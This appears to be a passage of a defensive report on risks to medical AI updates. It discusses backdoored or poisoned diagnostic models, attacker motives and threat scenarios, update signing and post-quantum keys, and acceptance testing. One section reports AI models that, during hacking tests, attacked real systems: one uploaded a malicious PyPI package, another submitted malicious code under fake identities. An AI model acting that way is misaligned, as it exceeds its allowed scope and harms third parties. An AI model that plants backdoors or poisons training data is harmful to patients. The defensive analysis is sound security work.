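For most of these patients, the error was too small to matter. Geddes points out that the main risk was to patients whose score fell on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. In 2016, the threshold for statins was 10%, so a patient with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might never have heard about the drugs. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need to see their doctor again, and the regulator judged the overall risk to be low (MHRA, 2016).

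Recalculating the scores could not fully identify who had received the wrong treatment. The new scores used current records, so a higher score might only mean that the patient was older. Some patients taking statins because of an old score above 10% now scored below 10%, but the drugs had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could say what their risk would have been without treatment.

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to detect poisoned training data, and more than a year if the poisoning happened at a vendor of foundation models, though these figures are informed guesses. The QRISK2 fault lasted seven years even though nobody was trying to hide it. This suggests that small errors can last much longer than those estimates, because a doctor who sees a score of 9% has no reason to suspect that it should be 11%.

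### Missed findings, false alarms and wrong triage order

False alarms are much easier to notice than missed findings, mainly because most people who attend screening are healthy. The targeted group in the example includes 49,700 women without cancer. If the attacker instead made the AI wrongly flag an extra 45% of them, it would produce about 22,400 extra false alarms a year. The average hospital would see 45 extra false alarms a year, compared with 0.27 extra misses. Radiologists would dismiss many of the flags on sight and further tests would settle most of the rest, so the hospital would soon have evidence that something was wrong.

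The NHS readers handled false alarms fairly well. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly judged the cases healthy 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. Less experienced readers may do worse. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as normal, down from 63%, while the ratings of very experienced readers did not change.

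False alarms still do harm. Patients may have needless tests and biopsies, and radiologists lose time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the NHS readers spent 34 seconds on a case with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none. Radiologists who see too many false marks may also start to ignore the correct ones.

A wrong triage order delays a diagnosis without changing it. Without AI, a radiologist who spends four minutes on each scan will finish the tenth in line after 40 minutes. If the AI fails to flag that scan and moves five later ones ahead of it, the patient waits an hour. The delay may not matter for a slow-growing cancer, but it could for a bleed or a stroke. Sánchez cites a trial at four stroke centers in which software that detected blocked brain arteries and alerted the team brought treatment forward by about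 11 minutes. An update that silently stopped those alerts would lose that time, and perhaps more if staff had come to wait for them. The trial was not designed to show whether the 11 minutes improved recovery.

Hospitals could easily overlook this kind of error. The final report is correct, so reviewing missed diagnoses would not reveal it. To detect it, hospitals would have to compare how long patients with urgent findings waited before and after the update.

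## How likely a deliberate attack is

A deliberate attack that changes diagnoses at many hospitals is possible but probably much rarer than an ordinary fault, and nobody has the data to estimate its likelihood reliably. Skeptics know of no malicious update that has caused wrong diagnoses. They add that criminals earn more from ransomware and stolen data, and that faults like the one in QRISK2 give patients wrong results without any attacker. Others reply that intruders have already had the necessary access, as in the MONAI Label attack. They also argue that states and insiders may have motives other than money, and that a well-made attack would look like normal error.

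### What the lack of known cases proves

Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies, but they describe their attack scenarios as projections that are not based on any documented incident. In the Karolinska Institutet interview *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said he was not suggesting that anyone was currently poisoning health care AI.

An attack that nobody recognized would be missing from the record, though. Suppose attacks happen at random, *r* times a year on average, and investigators recognize a share *d* of them. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then

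e^(−*rdT*)

If investigators recognize every attack, a rate of 0.3 attacks a year (about one every three years) would give a 5% chance of ten years without a known attack. If they recognize only one attack in five, a rate of 1.5 a year would give the same chance. These are upper limits based on assumed numbers, and the true rate could be close to zero. But ten years without a known attack can't rule out one every few years, especially since the QRISK2 errors went unnoticed for seven years.

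### What known attackers have done

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of who attacks health care, though despite its title it covers only 2017 to 2024. The researchers started from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. They selected every entry that at least one authoritative source had linked to an attack on health care, which gave them 25 hacking groups, 14 families of malware and 5 campaigns. For these 44 entries, the catalogue contains 1,214 records of 333 different methods. The researchers also matched health care software to CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and found 679 vulnerabilities, including 188 linked to ransomware.

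Methods for avoiding detection were the largest category every year, making up 15 to 20% of the records. Twelve of the 44 entries involved logging in with real users' accounts, which leaves few unusual traces. Five campaigns lasted 517 days on average. Somebody preparing to alter a medical model would need this kind of patience and stealth, which some attackers of health care clearly already have.

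The study can't show how often attacks happen, because it counts methods rather than attacks. It includes every method a group is known to use, whether or not the group used it against a hospital. The dates reflect when MITRE created each entry, which may explain why methods of breaking in fall from 9.0% of the records to zero even though attackers still break in. The 517 days measure how long a campaign ran, which isn't necessarily how long the intruders stayed in any one network.

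Rahi and colleagues also argue that the same groups threaten clinical AI, based on a second MITRE catalogue, which covers attacks on AI systems. MITRE itself links 33 of its general methods to that catalogue, and the researchers inferred the remaining links. This shows that a method such as using a stolen account would work against a company that trains diagnostic models, but not that any of the groups has tried to alter such a model. Most of the groups in the study are Chinese state groups that gather information or ransomware gangs that want money.

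### What altered diagnoses would gain an attacker

Extortion is the most common reason to attack a hospital. *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, a Think Global Health article by the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, reports that the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025 and 355 on critical manufacturing, the next most affected sector. Ransomware makes money because its effects are immediately obvious. Hospitals have to divert ambulances and delay treatment, which puts them under pressure to pay. An altered model creates no such pressure until the attacker reveals it, and the hospital can then switch the product off and have radiologists read the scans without it. The attacker could instead threaten the vendor, which stands to lose its customers. But an attacker who can prove they had access to the vendor's build system can make that threat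 without changing any diagnoses.

Clinical software has already been manipulated for profit, although the case involved no AI and no intruder. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a maker of electronic health records software, would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted taking payments from an opioid manufacturer in return for on-screen alerts meant to make doctors prescribe more opioids. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that insurers might want an AI that reduces claims, or drug companies one that favours their products. Judging by the Practice Fusion case, such a company would probably find it easier to pay the vendor than to hack it. Outsiders have less to gain from biasing a model, because it earns them nothing directly, whereas they can sell stolen records at once.

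Attackers have also tried sabotage that resembles altering a model. *It's not just supermarkets* (Lotz, 2026) describes an attack on a refrigeration supplier in France in November 2026. The hackers raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds in cold rooms that held blood plasma, and alarms caught the changes before they did any damage. France had blamed an Iranian military unit for attacks on shops' refrigerators the month before, but did not publicly say who was behind this one. The hackers went through a supplier and changed only settings, much as an attacker might change the threshold of the head-scan product. The plasma survived because a cold room can have an alarm that goes off when it gets too warm, but no such alarm goes off when a model misses a bleed.

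A state that wants to frighten or coerce another country would still gain little from errors that nobody notices. Destructive software like NotPetya would serve that aim much better. Tampering makes more sense for a state that wants to do deniable harm or prepare an attack years in advance. Abtahi and colleagues raise the possibility that a state could plant a weakness in peacetime and activate it in a crisis.

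An attacker could try to harm one chosen person by planting a backdoor that responds only to that patient's scans. This would appeal to an attacker mainly because a death from a missed cancer would look natural. However, the person would have to develop a disease the backdoor hides and go to a hospital that uses the altered product, and the doctor would have to believe the result. Somebody who can put a trigger on the scan can also usually alter the image itself, which would mislead the radiologist too.

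A competitor has the weakest motive to attack. It wants the rival product to fail in public, so hidden errors don't help it until someone discovers them. Testing the product and publishing its failures, as outside researchers did with the sepsis model, is legal and much cheaper than an attack.

This leaves states and insiders as the most likely attackers. An insider with a grudge or an ideological aim doesn't need to break in and may not care about profit. In most of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker needs only the routine access to training data that a technician or data analyst has. But an insider who chooses slow, hidden harm to patients must be unusual, since someone who only wants to hurt an employer could delete files in an afternoon.

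### The projected attack on a foundation model vendor

Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight scenarios and consider an attack on a vendor of medical foundation models the most dangerous. In this scenario, a state, a competitor or an employee of the vendor slips 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples into the pretraining data. The samples create a backdoor that survives when hospitals fine-tune the model for their own use. Their estimates of 50 to 200 institutions affected and more than a year undetected come from this scenario. Each hospital would see only a few of the errors, contracts would stop it from examining the model closely, and the vendor would have reasons to deny the problem.

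The estimates come from expert judgment informed by laboratory studies. Abtahi and colleagues also rated their confidence in each scenario, reserving "high" for those that health care studies directly support. None of the eight scenarios got "high", five, including the attack on the vendor, got "medium", and three got "low". These ratings reflect how well research supports each scenario, not how likely somebody is to attempt it.

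The estimate of more than a year is believable, because the SolarWinds backdoor went undetected for more than eight months even though it had to communicate with its operators. Abtahi and colleagues also cite SolarWinds as a precedent, but it is less useful for judging how likely an attack is, because those intruders wanted to steal secrets.

One of the low-confidence scenarios requires no hacking. The attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI software records the false histories in its notes on the visits, and the health system's other models are later trained on them. Abtahi and colleagues put the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. That is affordable for a state or a large company, but any of the several hundred participants could reveal the plan, and the attacker would wait more than a year for a result that is hard to check.

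### How AI changes the cost of an attack

Warnings from the British and US governments became much more urgent in late 2026. On November 3 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the country could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

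On November 13, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents carry out most of a break-in by themselves (reposted by JC Post as *FBI warning*, 2026). Its developer intended it for authorized security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. The FBI says attackers have used it since at least August against many sectors, including health care, and that it lets people with little technical expertise run complex attacks. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

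The alert describes two incidents directly relevant to update channels. In one, agents found exposed cloud credentials and used them to modify a system that distributes iOS apps. In the other, attackers compromised a supply chain serving customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of those customers' systems.

On December 5 the FBI issued a further warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes a broader shift to "largely automated" attacks. The FBI says attackers are also taking over the accounts and access tokens that programs use to identify themselves to each other. A manufacturer's build system and update servers typically rely on such credentials. The FBI uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order directs it to (Skinner, *FBI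 issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

The NCSC's November warning is partly reassuring. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the weaknesses these attackers exploit are not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. The agency names six tools, including Cairn, which the MONAI Label attacker used. Being easy to detect is a bigger problem for an attacker who needs an altered model to stay in use for a year than for a thief who leaves within three hours.

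The likelihood of a deliberate attack may already be changing. On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute. The test had no planted flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

AI doesn't give anyone a new reason to alter diagnoses. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But the number of attacks depends on opportunities as well as goals. If one in 10,000 intruders who reach a medical supplier would tamper with a model, and AI makes such break-ins ten times more common, tampering also becomes ten times more common. AI could also raise the share of intruders who tamper, by supplying the machine learning skills that a resentful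 employee or a ransomware gang lacks.

### A malicious package that nobody ordered

AI agents have also tampered with public software without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site for Python packages.

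Hakan (2026) identifies the package as mlflow-ui in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter. The name resembles that of MLflow, a popular open-source tool for tracking models during training, so the people who installed the package could easily have included medical AI developers.

Human decisions still played a part. People had set the model a hacking task and turned off its usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. But they meant it to attack a simulation, and the model chose to target a real public site. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub in a separate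 test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately provided internet access.

Neither model targeted medicine. The cases matter because the arguments about what an attacker would gain don't apply to an agent that attacks whatever blocks its task. Such an agent would be more likely to steal credentials or break a product than to produce selective errors, which take deliberate design. A manufacturer's ordinary tests are also most likely to catch crude damage of that kind.

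## How updates are signed and what a signature proves

An attacker who tampers with an update, whether a state, an insider or an AI agent, still needs the hospital's product to accept the altered file. A well-designed product checks an update's digital signature before installing it. This check stops an attacker who alters the file on a download server or on its way to the hospital, but not one who altered it before the manufacturer signed it.

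### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one line of settings or a hundred million weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash that a vendor publishes next to a download, often under the name "checksum", catches accidental damage but not an attacker. Suppose the head-scan manufacturer keeps its weights and their hash on the same server. An intruder who replaces the weights can compute the new file's hash and post that too, and the hospital's check will pass. Signing prevents this, because it takes a secret that the intruder lacks:

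1. The manufacturer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it builds into every product.
2. For each release, it hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. It sends out the file and the signature together.
4. The product hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash. If it doesn't, the product refuses the update.

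The public key has to be in the product beforehand. If it arrived with the update, an intruder could simply send a different one.

RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how the two keys fit together. The public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent. Take *N* = 3 × 11 = 33 and a public exponent of 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If a file's hash is 4, its signature is the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33:

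4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The product computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker changes the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the product refuses the file. Signing the new file requires the private exponent, and the best-known way to find it is to factor *N* into its two primes. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys use an *N* of 2048 bits or more, which is over 600 digits. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it, to block some shortcuts.

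### What the signature has to cover

A medical AI update consists of several files. The manufacturer can cover them all with one signature by signing a manifest, a list of the files and their hashes. The manifest below is for version 1.1 of the invented head-scan product.

| Entry | Value | Attack it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Head-scan bleed detector | Installing a genuine package meant for another product |
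| Version number | 1.1 | Forced rollback to version 1.0 |
| Expiry date | June 30, 2027 | Hiding newer versions indefinitely |
| Program code | Hash 4be1… | Altering the program or its open-source packages |
| Weights | Hash a07c… | Lowering the bias or inserting a backdoor |
| Image preprocessing | Hash 91d6… | Lowering the upper density limit from 80 to 40 |
| Decision threshold | Hash e358… | Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 |

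A manifest that covered only the weights would leave the code open to attack. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that tampers with a software library that supplies random numbers to image generators. The attacker can then dictate the picture a generator produces without changing its weights file.

Signatures alone don't prevent rollback, because an old package still has a valid signature. Version 1.0 of the head-scan product missed small bleeds on images from a new type of scanner. An attacker who kept a copy could offer it to hospitals as an update, and every hash would match. The product can prevent this by recording the highest version it has installed and rejecting anything lower. If version 1.1 turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer can re-release the old weights as version 1.2.

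An attacker who controls the hospital's internet connection could also hold back version 1.2 and keep sending the product the manifest for 1.1. If the manufacturer regularly issues new manifests with expiry dates, the product will detect when the last one it received has expired. It should then warn the hospital but keep running, because otherwise anyone who could block the connection could switch it off. An attacker who can set back the product's clock can defeat this check.

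A manufacturer might leave the threshold out of the manifest so that hospitals can adjust it to reduce false alarms. Anyone who can edit the settings file could then raise it from 0.50 to 0.75. In the earlier example with five patients, this lowers sensitivity from 100% to 33%, and the signature and all the remaining hashes still pass. One solution is to sign a permitted range instead, such as 0.45 to 0.55, and have the product reject any setting outside it. The product would catch all three patients with bleeding at any threshold in that range.

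The product should repeat these checks whenever it starts, because an intruder in the hospital's network could change the files after installation. An intruder with full control of the computer could also replace the checking program. Some devices therefore keep the public key, or a hash of it, in permanent hardware and check the software before running it. This makes the check harder to attack, but it also makes the key hard to change.

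### Protecting the keys

Signing offers no protection if an attacker steals the private key. The Update Framework (TUF), a free design based on academic research published in 2010, limits the damage by dividing signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its key signs | What a thief could do with this key alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | Replace every other key |
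| Targets | The hashes of the files in each release | Very little, because the snapshot and timestamp must confirm a new release |
| Snapshot | A list of which signed manifests are current | Very little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived note identifying the latest snapshot | Keep products from learning about new versions |

The timestamp key has to be on a connected computer because the manufacturer uses it as often as every day. The manufacturer can keep the root and targets keys offline and require several people to sign, such as three of five root key holders. An intruder on the update server could then delay updates but couldn't release a false one. If someone steals a key other than a root key, the root key holders can sign a new list of keys, and products will switch to it automatically.

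The update server needs this kind of protection. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts update servers as part of the medical device system because a threat to any part of that system can compromise the device. In the NotPetya case, the attackers seem to have controlled both M.E.Doc's update servers and its signing keys. With TUF and offline keys, breaking into the servers would not have been enough to send out a malicious update.

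Manufacturers can also keep a private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files internally without exposing the key. An intruder can't copy the key but may still be able to get the module to sign a malicious file. Requiring two employees to approve each release from separate computers makes that harder.

A public log can reveal signatures that the manufacturer didn't intend. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs a log to which anyone can add an entry but from which nobody should be able to remove one. The log combines hashes in pairs until a single one is left. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a hash function *H*, the final hash is

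*H*( *H*( *H*(*a*), *H*(*b*) ), *H*( *H*(*c*), *H*(*d*) ) )

Changing any old entry changes this final hash, so anyone who saved an earlier copy can detect the change. Proving that the log contains a particular signature takes two other hashes in this example, and about 20 in a log of a million entries. A product can require this proof before it installs an update. A thief with the manufacturer's key would have to enter the false signature in the log, where the manufacturer could see it. The same requirement would also expose a special version made for a single hospital. But the log only records signatures, so somebody at the manufacturer has to watch it and act on any that don't belong there.

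### A valid signature on a harmful file

A signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact file, not that the file is safe. SolarWinds signed its compromised product, and its customers' signature checks passed. A check would also pass if someone lowered the head-scan model's bias term before the manufacturer signed the weights, or if the training labels had been wrong.

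Manufacturers can narrow this gap by recording how they made each file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021 and an open-source security foundation now maintains, sets three levels for such build records:

- At level 1, the build system produces a provenance record, which states what it built, from which source and by what process.
- At level 2, a hosted build service makes the record and signs it, so a developer can't easily forge one on a laptop.
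- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

A hospital or manufacturer can refuse files that lack the right record. If users had insisted on a record from the project's normal build service, that would probably have stopped the malicious versions of LiteLLM, whose code was never in the public repository. It would have been less useful against the SolarWinds intruders, who controlled the build server, because a compromised build service can sign a false record.

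Reproducible builds address that problem. Developers remove every source of variation from the build, such as the date and the order in which the computer reads files, so that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Someone else can then build the product on a separate computer and compare hashes, much as SolarWinds now compares the results of its three build environments.

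A manufacturer can also make training reproducible by fixing the random choices and using the same hardware and software versions, but this often slows training, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large foundation model. Recording the hashes of the training data, the pretrained model and the resulting weights at each step takes much less computation. The manufacturer can then confirm that the weights it signs are the ones it tested, which rules out a substitution between testing and signing. If someone altered the labels before they were first hashed, all these records would be accurate and the model would still be bad. Detecting this requires testing the model on actual scans.

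### Signing pretrained models

A manufacturer that downloads a pretrained model needs the same assurance from its supplier. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a specification for signing models. A model can consist of dozens of files, so the supplier's software hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the model's format unchanged. Suppliers can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online identity.

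Checking such a signature would protect a manufacturer from someone who takes over a deleted account's name, an attack Unit 42 demonstrated, because the new owner would not have the original publisher's key. But the new owner could sign the replacement with a new key, so the manufacturer must know in advance whose signature to expect.

Large companies were the first to adopt model signing. In March 2025, NVIDIA started signing the models it publishes in its catalogue, and Google worked on a prototype for Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. Neither step obliged other publishers to sign. A medical manufacturer that builds on a university's model may well find no signature to check. It can then only record the hash of the first copy it downloads and make sure that later copies match.

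### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, usually with each one's name, version and supplier. It is mainly useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component. When the flaw in the Log4j software library became public, a hospital with SBOMs for all its devices could have searched them for Log4j instead of asking every manufacturer.

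An AI bill of materials adds the pretrained model, the datasets and how the developer trained and tested the final model. Both common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for this information. It could help trace affected products after an attack like the one on the MONAI Label server. If the university had supplied labels to manufacturers, the manufacturers' AI bills of materials would show which products had used them.

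These lists can't show whether a component is what it is listed as. The malicious LiteLLM version would have appeared in an SBOM as an ordinary entry with a normal version number. An AI bill of materials can correctly name a dataset whose labels somebody has altered. It may also omit things that went into a foundation model because the developer didn't know about them. A list can include hashes, which identify a file but don't measure its quality. The manufacturer should sign the list too, because otherwise an intruder could delete an entry.

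### The 2026 attacks on RSA

Forging a signature is much harder than stealing a key, but in 2026 it became easier for short RSA keys. On September 3, Eric Lu announced that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number published as a challenge (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Weis published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). He had used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Before these two results, the record had been 829 bits since 2020.

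These records don't come close to the 2048-bit keys that are the usual minimum today. The work needed by the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit one, which is the estimate given by *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records. If an 896-bit number takes 30 GPU-years, a 2048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

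For a 1024-bit key, the formula gives only about 30 times the work of the 896-bit record, or roughly 900 GPU-years. A company with 3,000 GPUs could do that in about four months. Attackers may not need to factor the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of some uses of longer keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, further reduced the work needed to forge 1024-bit signatures. He adds that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

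Standards bodies have discouraged 1024-bit keys for years, so a new medical AI product should not use one, but an old device might. Its manufacturer should treat that as urgent, because anyone who forges the manufacturer's signature can send an update that every unit will accept.

### The weaknesses announced on December 5

A more serious but much vaguer warning followed on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in cryptographic methods widely used online while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting a program won't remove them, and users will have to switch to other algorithms. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

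The announcement did not name the affected algorithms. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA. If that is right, manufacturers that sign with 2048-bit RSA keys have some time. Those that use elliptic-curve signatures, the other common type, can't tell from the announcement whether their signatures are affected.

US agencies had already responded on December 2, saying the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" but asking industry to upgrade quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The head of Britain's NCSC told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a measured approach for most users. A hospital probably has critical systems, but attackers can still get in much more easily through unpatched servers and stolen passwords.

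### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. The replacements are post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because these use different mathematics. The table gives signature sizes at each scheme's highest security level, except for LMS, where the size depends on the settings. For comparison, a 2048-bit RSA signature takes 256 bytes.

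| Scheme | Security rests on | Signature size | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Structured lattices | 4,627 bytes | New doubts about the mathematics |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Hash functions | 29,792 bytes or more | Large signatures, slow signing |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Structured lattices | About 1,280 bytes | Hard to program safely |
| LMS (SP 800-208) | Hash functions | Often 1,500 bytes or more | The signer must never use the same one-time key twice |

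For a product with hundreds of megabytes of weights, even 30 kilobytes is negligible. It can matter in a small device with little memory.

The doubts about ML-DSA come from a separate finding that Anthropic published a few days before the joint announcement. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with extra structure. Anthropic's new method would let a quantum computer solve some of these problems much faster than expected, but only when the structured parts are extremely large. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use fixed, far smaller sizes. He advises people who already use them to change nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is the greater risk.

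CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, agrees that the standards still hold. The group estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, compared with about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. But the group also expects someone to improve the attack soon, and Otto reports that Anthropic itself is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

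CIRG recommends using the highest security level a product can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. A manufacturer could sign each update with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and make the product require both signatures, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. SLH-DSA alone may be the safest choice for a key that nobody can replace later, since its security depends only on the hash function, which the manifest needs anyway. It signs slowly, but that hardly matters for a manufacturer that releases a few updates a year.

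### Devices that stay in use for ten years

A hospital that buys a scanner with built-in AI in 2027 may still use it in 2037. NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?*, and a US executive order has moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch from 2035 to 2030. A scanner that could check only RSA signatures would rely on a disallowed method for at least its last two years.

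Post-quantum signatures are in one respect less urgent than post-quantum encryption. Spies can record encrypted patient data now and read it once they can break the encryption, but a signature forged in 2035 can't change an update that a hospital installed in 2027. Ryan says post-quantum encryption has spread faster than post-quantum signatures because of the threat of later decryption, although some companies have begun to sign software with ML-DSA.

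This reasoning holds only for devices whose keys the manufacturer can change in time. The manufacturer does this by sending an update that contains a new public key and the program for checking the new type of signature. It has to sign this update with the old key, because that is the only one the device recognizes. Once attackers can forge the old signature, they can send a false update containing their own key, and the device can't tell it from a real one. The manufacturer would then have to visit every machine, as Medtronic's staff did with USB drives. It should also make sure that updated devices stop accepting the old signature, because otherwise attackers could still forge it to install false updates.

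Most medical AI runs as ordinary software on a hospital or cloud server, so its manufacturer can usually make this change remotely. The change is harder for scanners, monitors and other equipment with a key in permanent hardware. NSA (2026) warns that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. It therefore advises buyers to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start, along with enough memory and processing power for later changes. This advice is for national security systems, whose new purchases must meet such requirements from January 1, 2027, but it applies equally well to a hospital choosing a scanner.

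For equipment already in use, a manufacturer could put a small server between the device and the internet. The server would pass on only updates with a valid post-quantum signature, and the device would keep checking the old type of signature. An attacker inside the hospital's network might still get around the server, so this would be a temporary measure and wouldn't make the old key safe.

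## Testing an update for hidden changes

A harmful file can carry a valid signature, so somebody has to test each new version on real images before patients depend on it. This acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that the version must pass, usually for accuracy on images whose correct diagnosis is known. Whether it catches tampering depends mainly on how many of the test images the tampering affects.

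### How many cancers a test needs

In the mammography example, the tampered update finds 45% of cancers instead of 90% in a targeted 5% of women, which lowers overall sensitivity from 90% to 87.75%. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of noticing this fall and accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a sound update. The number of cancer cases needed is

*n* = [ (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

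where *p*₀ is 0.90 and *p*₁ is 0.8775. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 1,170 cancers. The average hospital in the example sees 12 a year, so it would need almost a century to collect them.

Larger organizations can assemble large test sets. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, and its detection rates imply that these included about 2,000 cancers. But the researchers needed 39 months of follow-up to learn which women had cancers that screening had missed, so a test set this thorough is always a few years behind the newest scanners. The study also used a margin of 5%, so the AI could do slightly worse than the first human reader and still count as no worse. A manufacturer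 that applied the same margin to a new version would accept a tampered update whose performance stayed within it.

A tester who knows which group to examine needs far fewer cases. The tester could run the product on ten cancers from the targeted group and reject the update if it finds six or fewer. The tampered version fails this test about 90% of the time, and a sound version about 1%. A test set of 200 cancers would contain about ten from a group of this size, so the manufacturer may already have the images it needs.

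Usually, though, the tester doesn't know which group an attacker has chosen. If the tester checks 20 groups this way, a sound update has a 23% chance of failing at least one of them. Rejecting an update only when the product finds five or fewer cancers cuts that chance to about 3%, but it also lowers the chance of catching the tampered version to 74%. The attacker can also combine features, such as age, breast density and type of X-ray machine, to define a group that no tester has listed.

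Groups defined by equipment are easy to overlook. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes a mammography dataset in which 71% of the studies came from Hologic machines, 21% from Siemens and 7% from GE. A test set of 200 cancers in the same proportions would have about 15 from GE machines. One version of Hologic's software accounts for only 136 of the roughly 40,000 studies, so the test set would have an even chance of containing no cancers from it.

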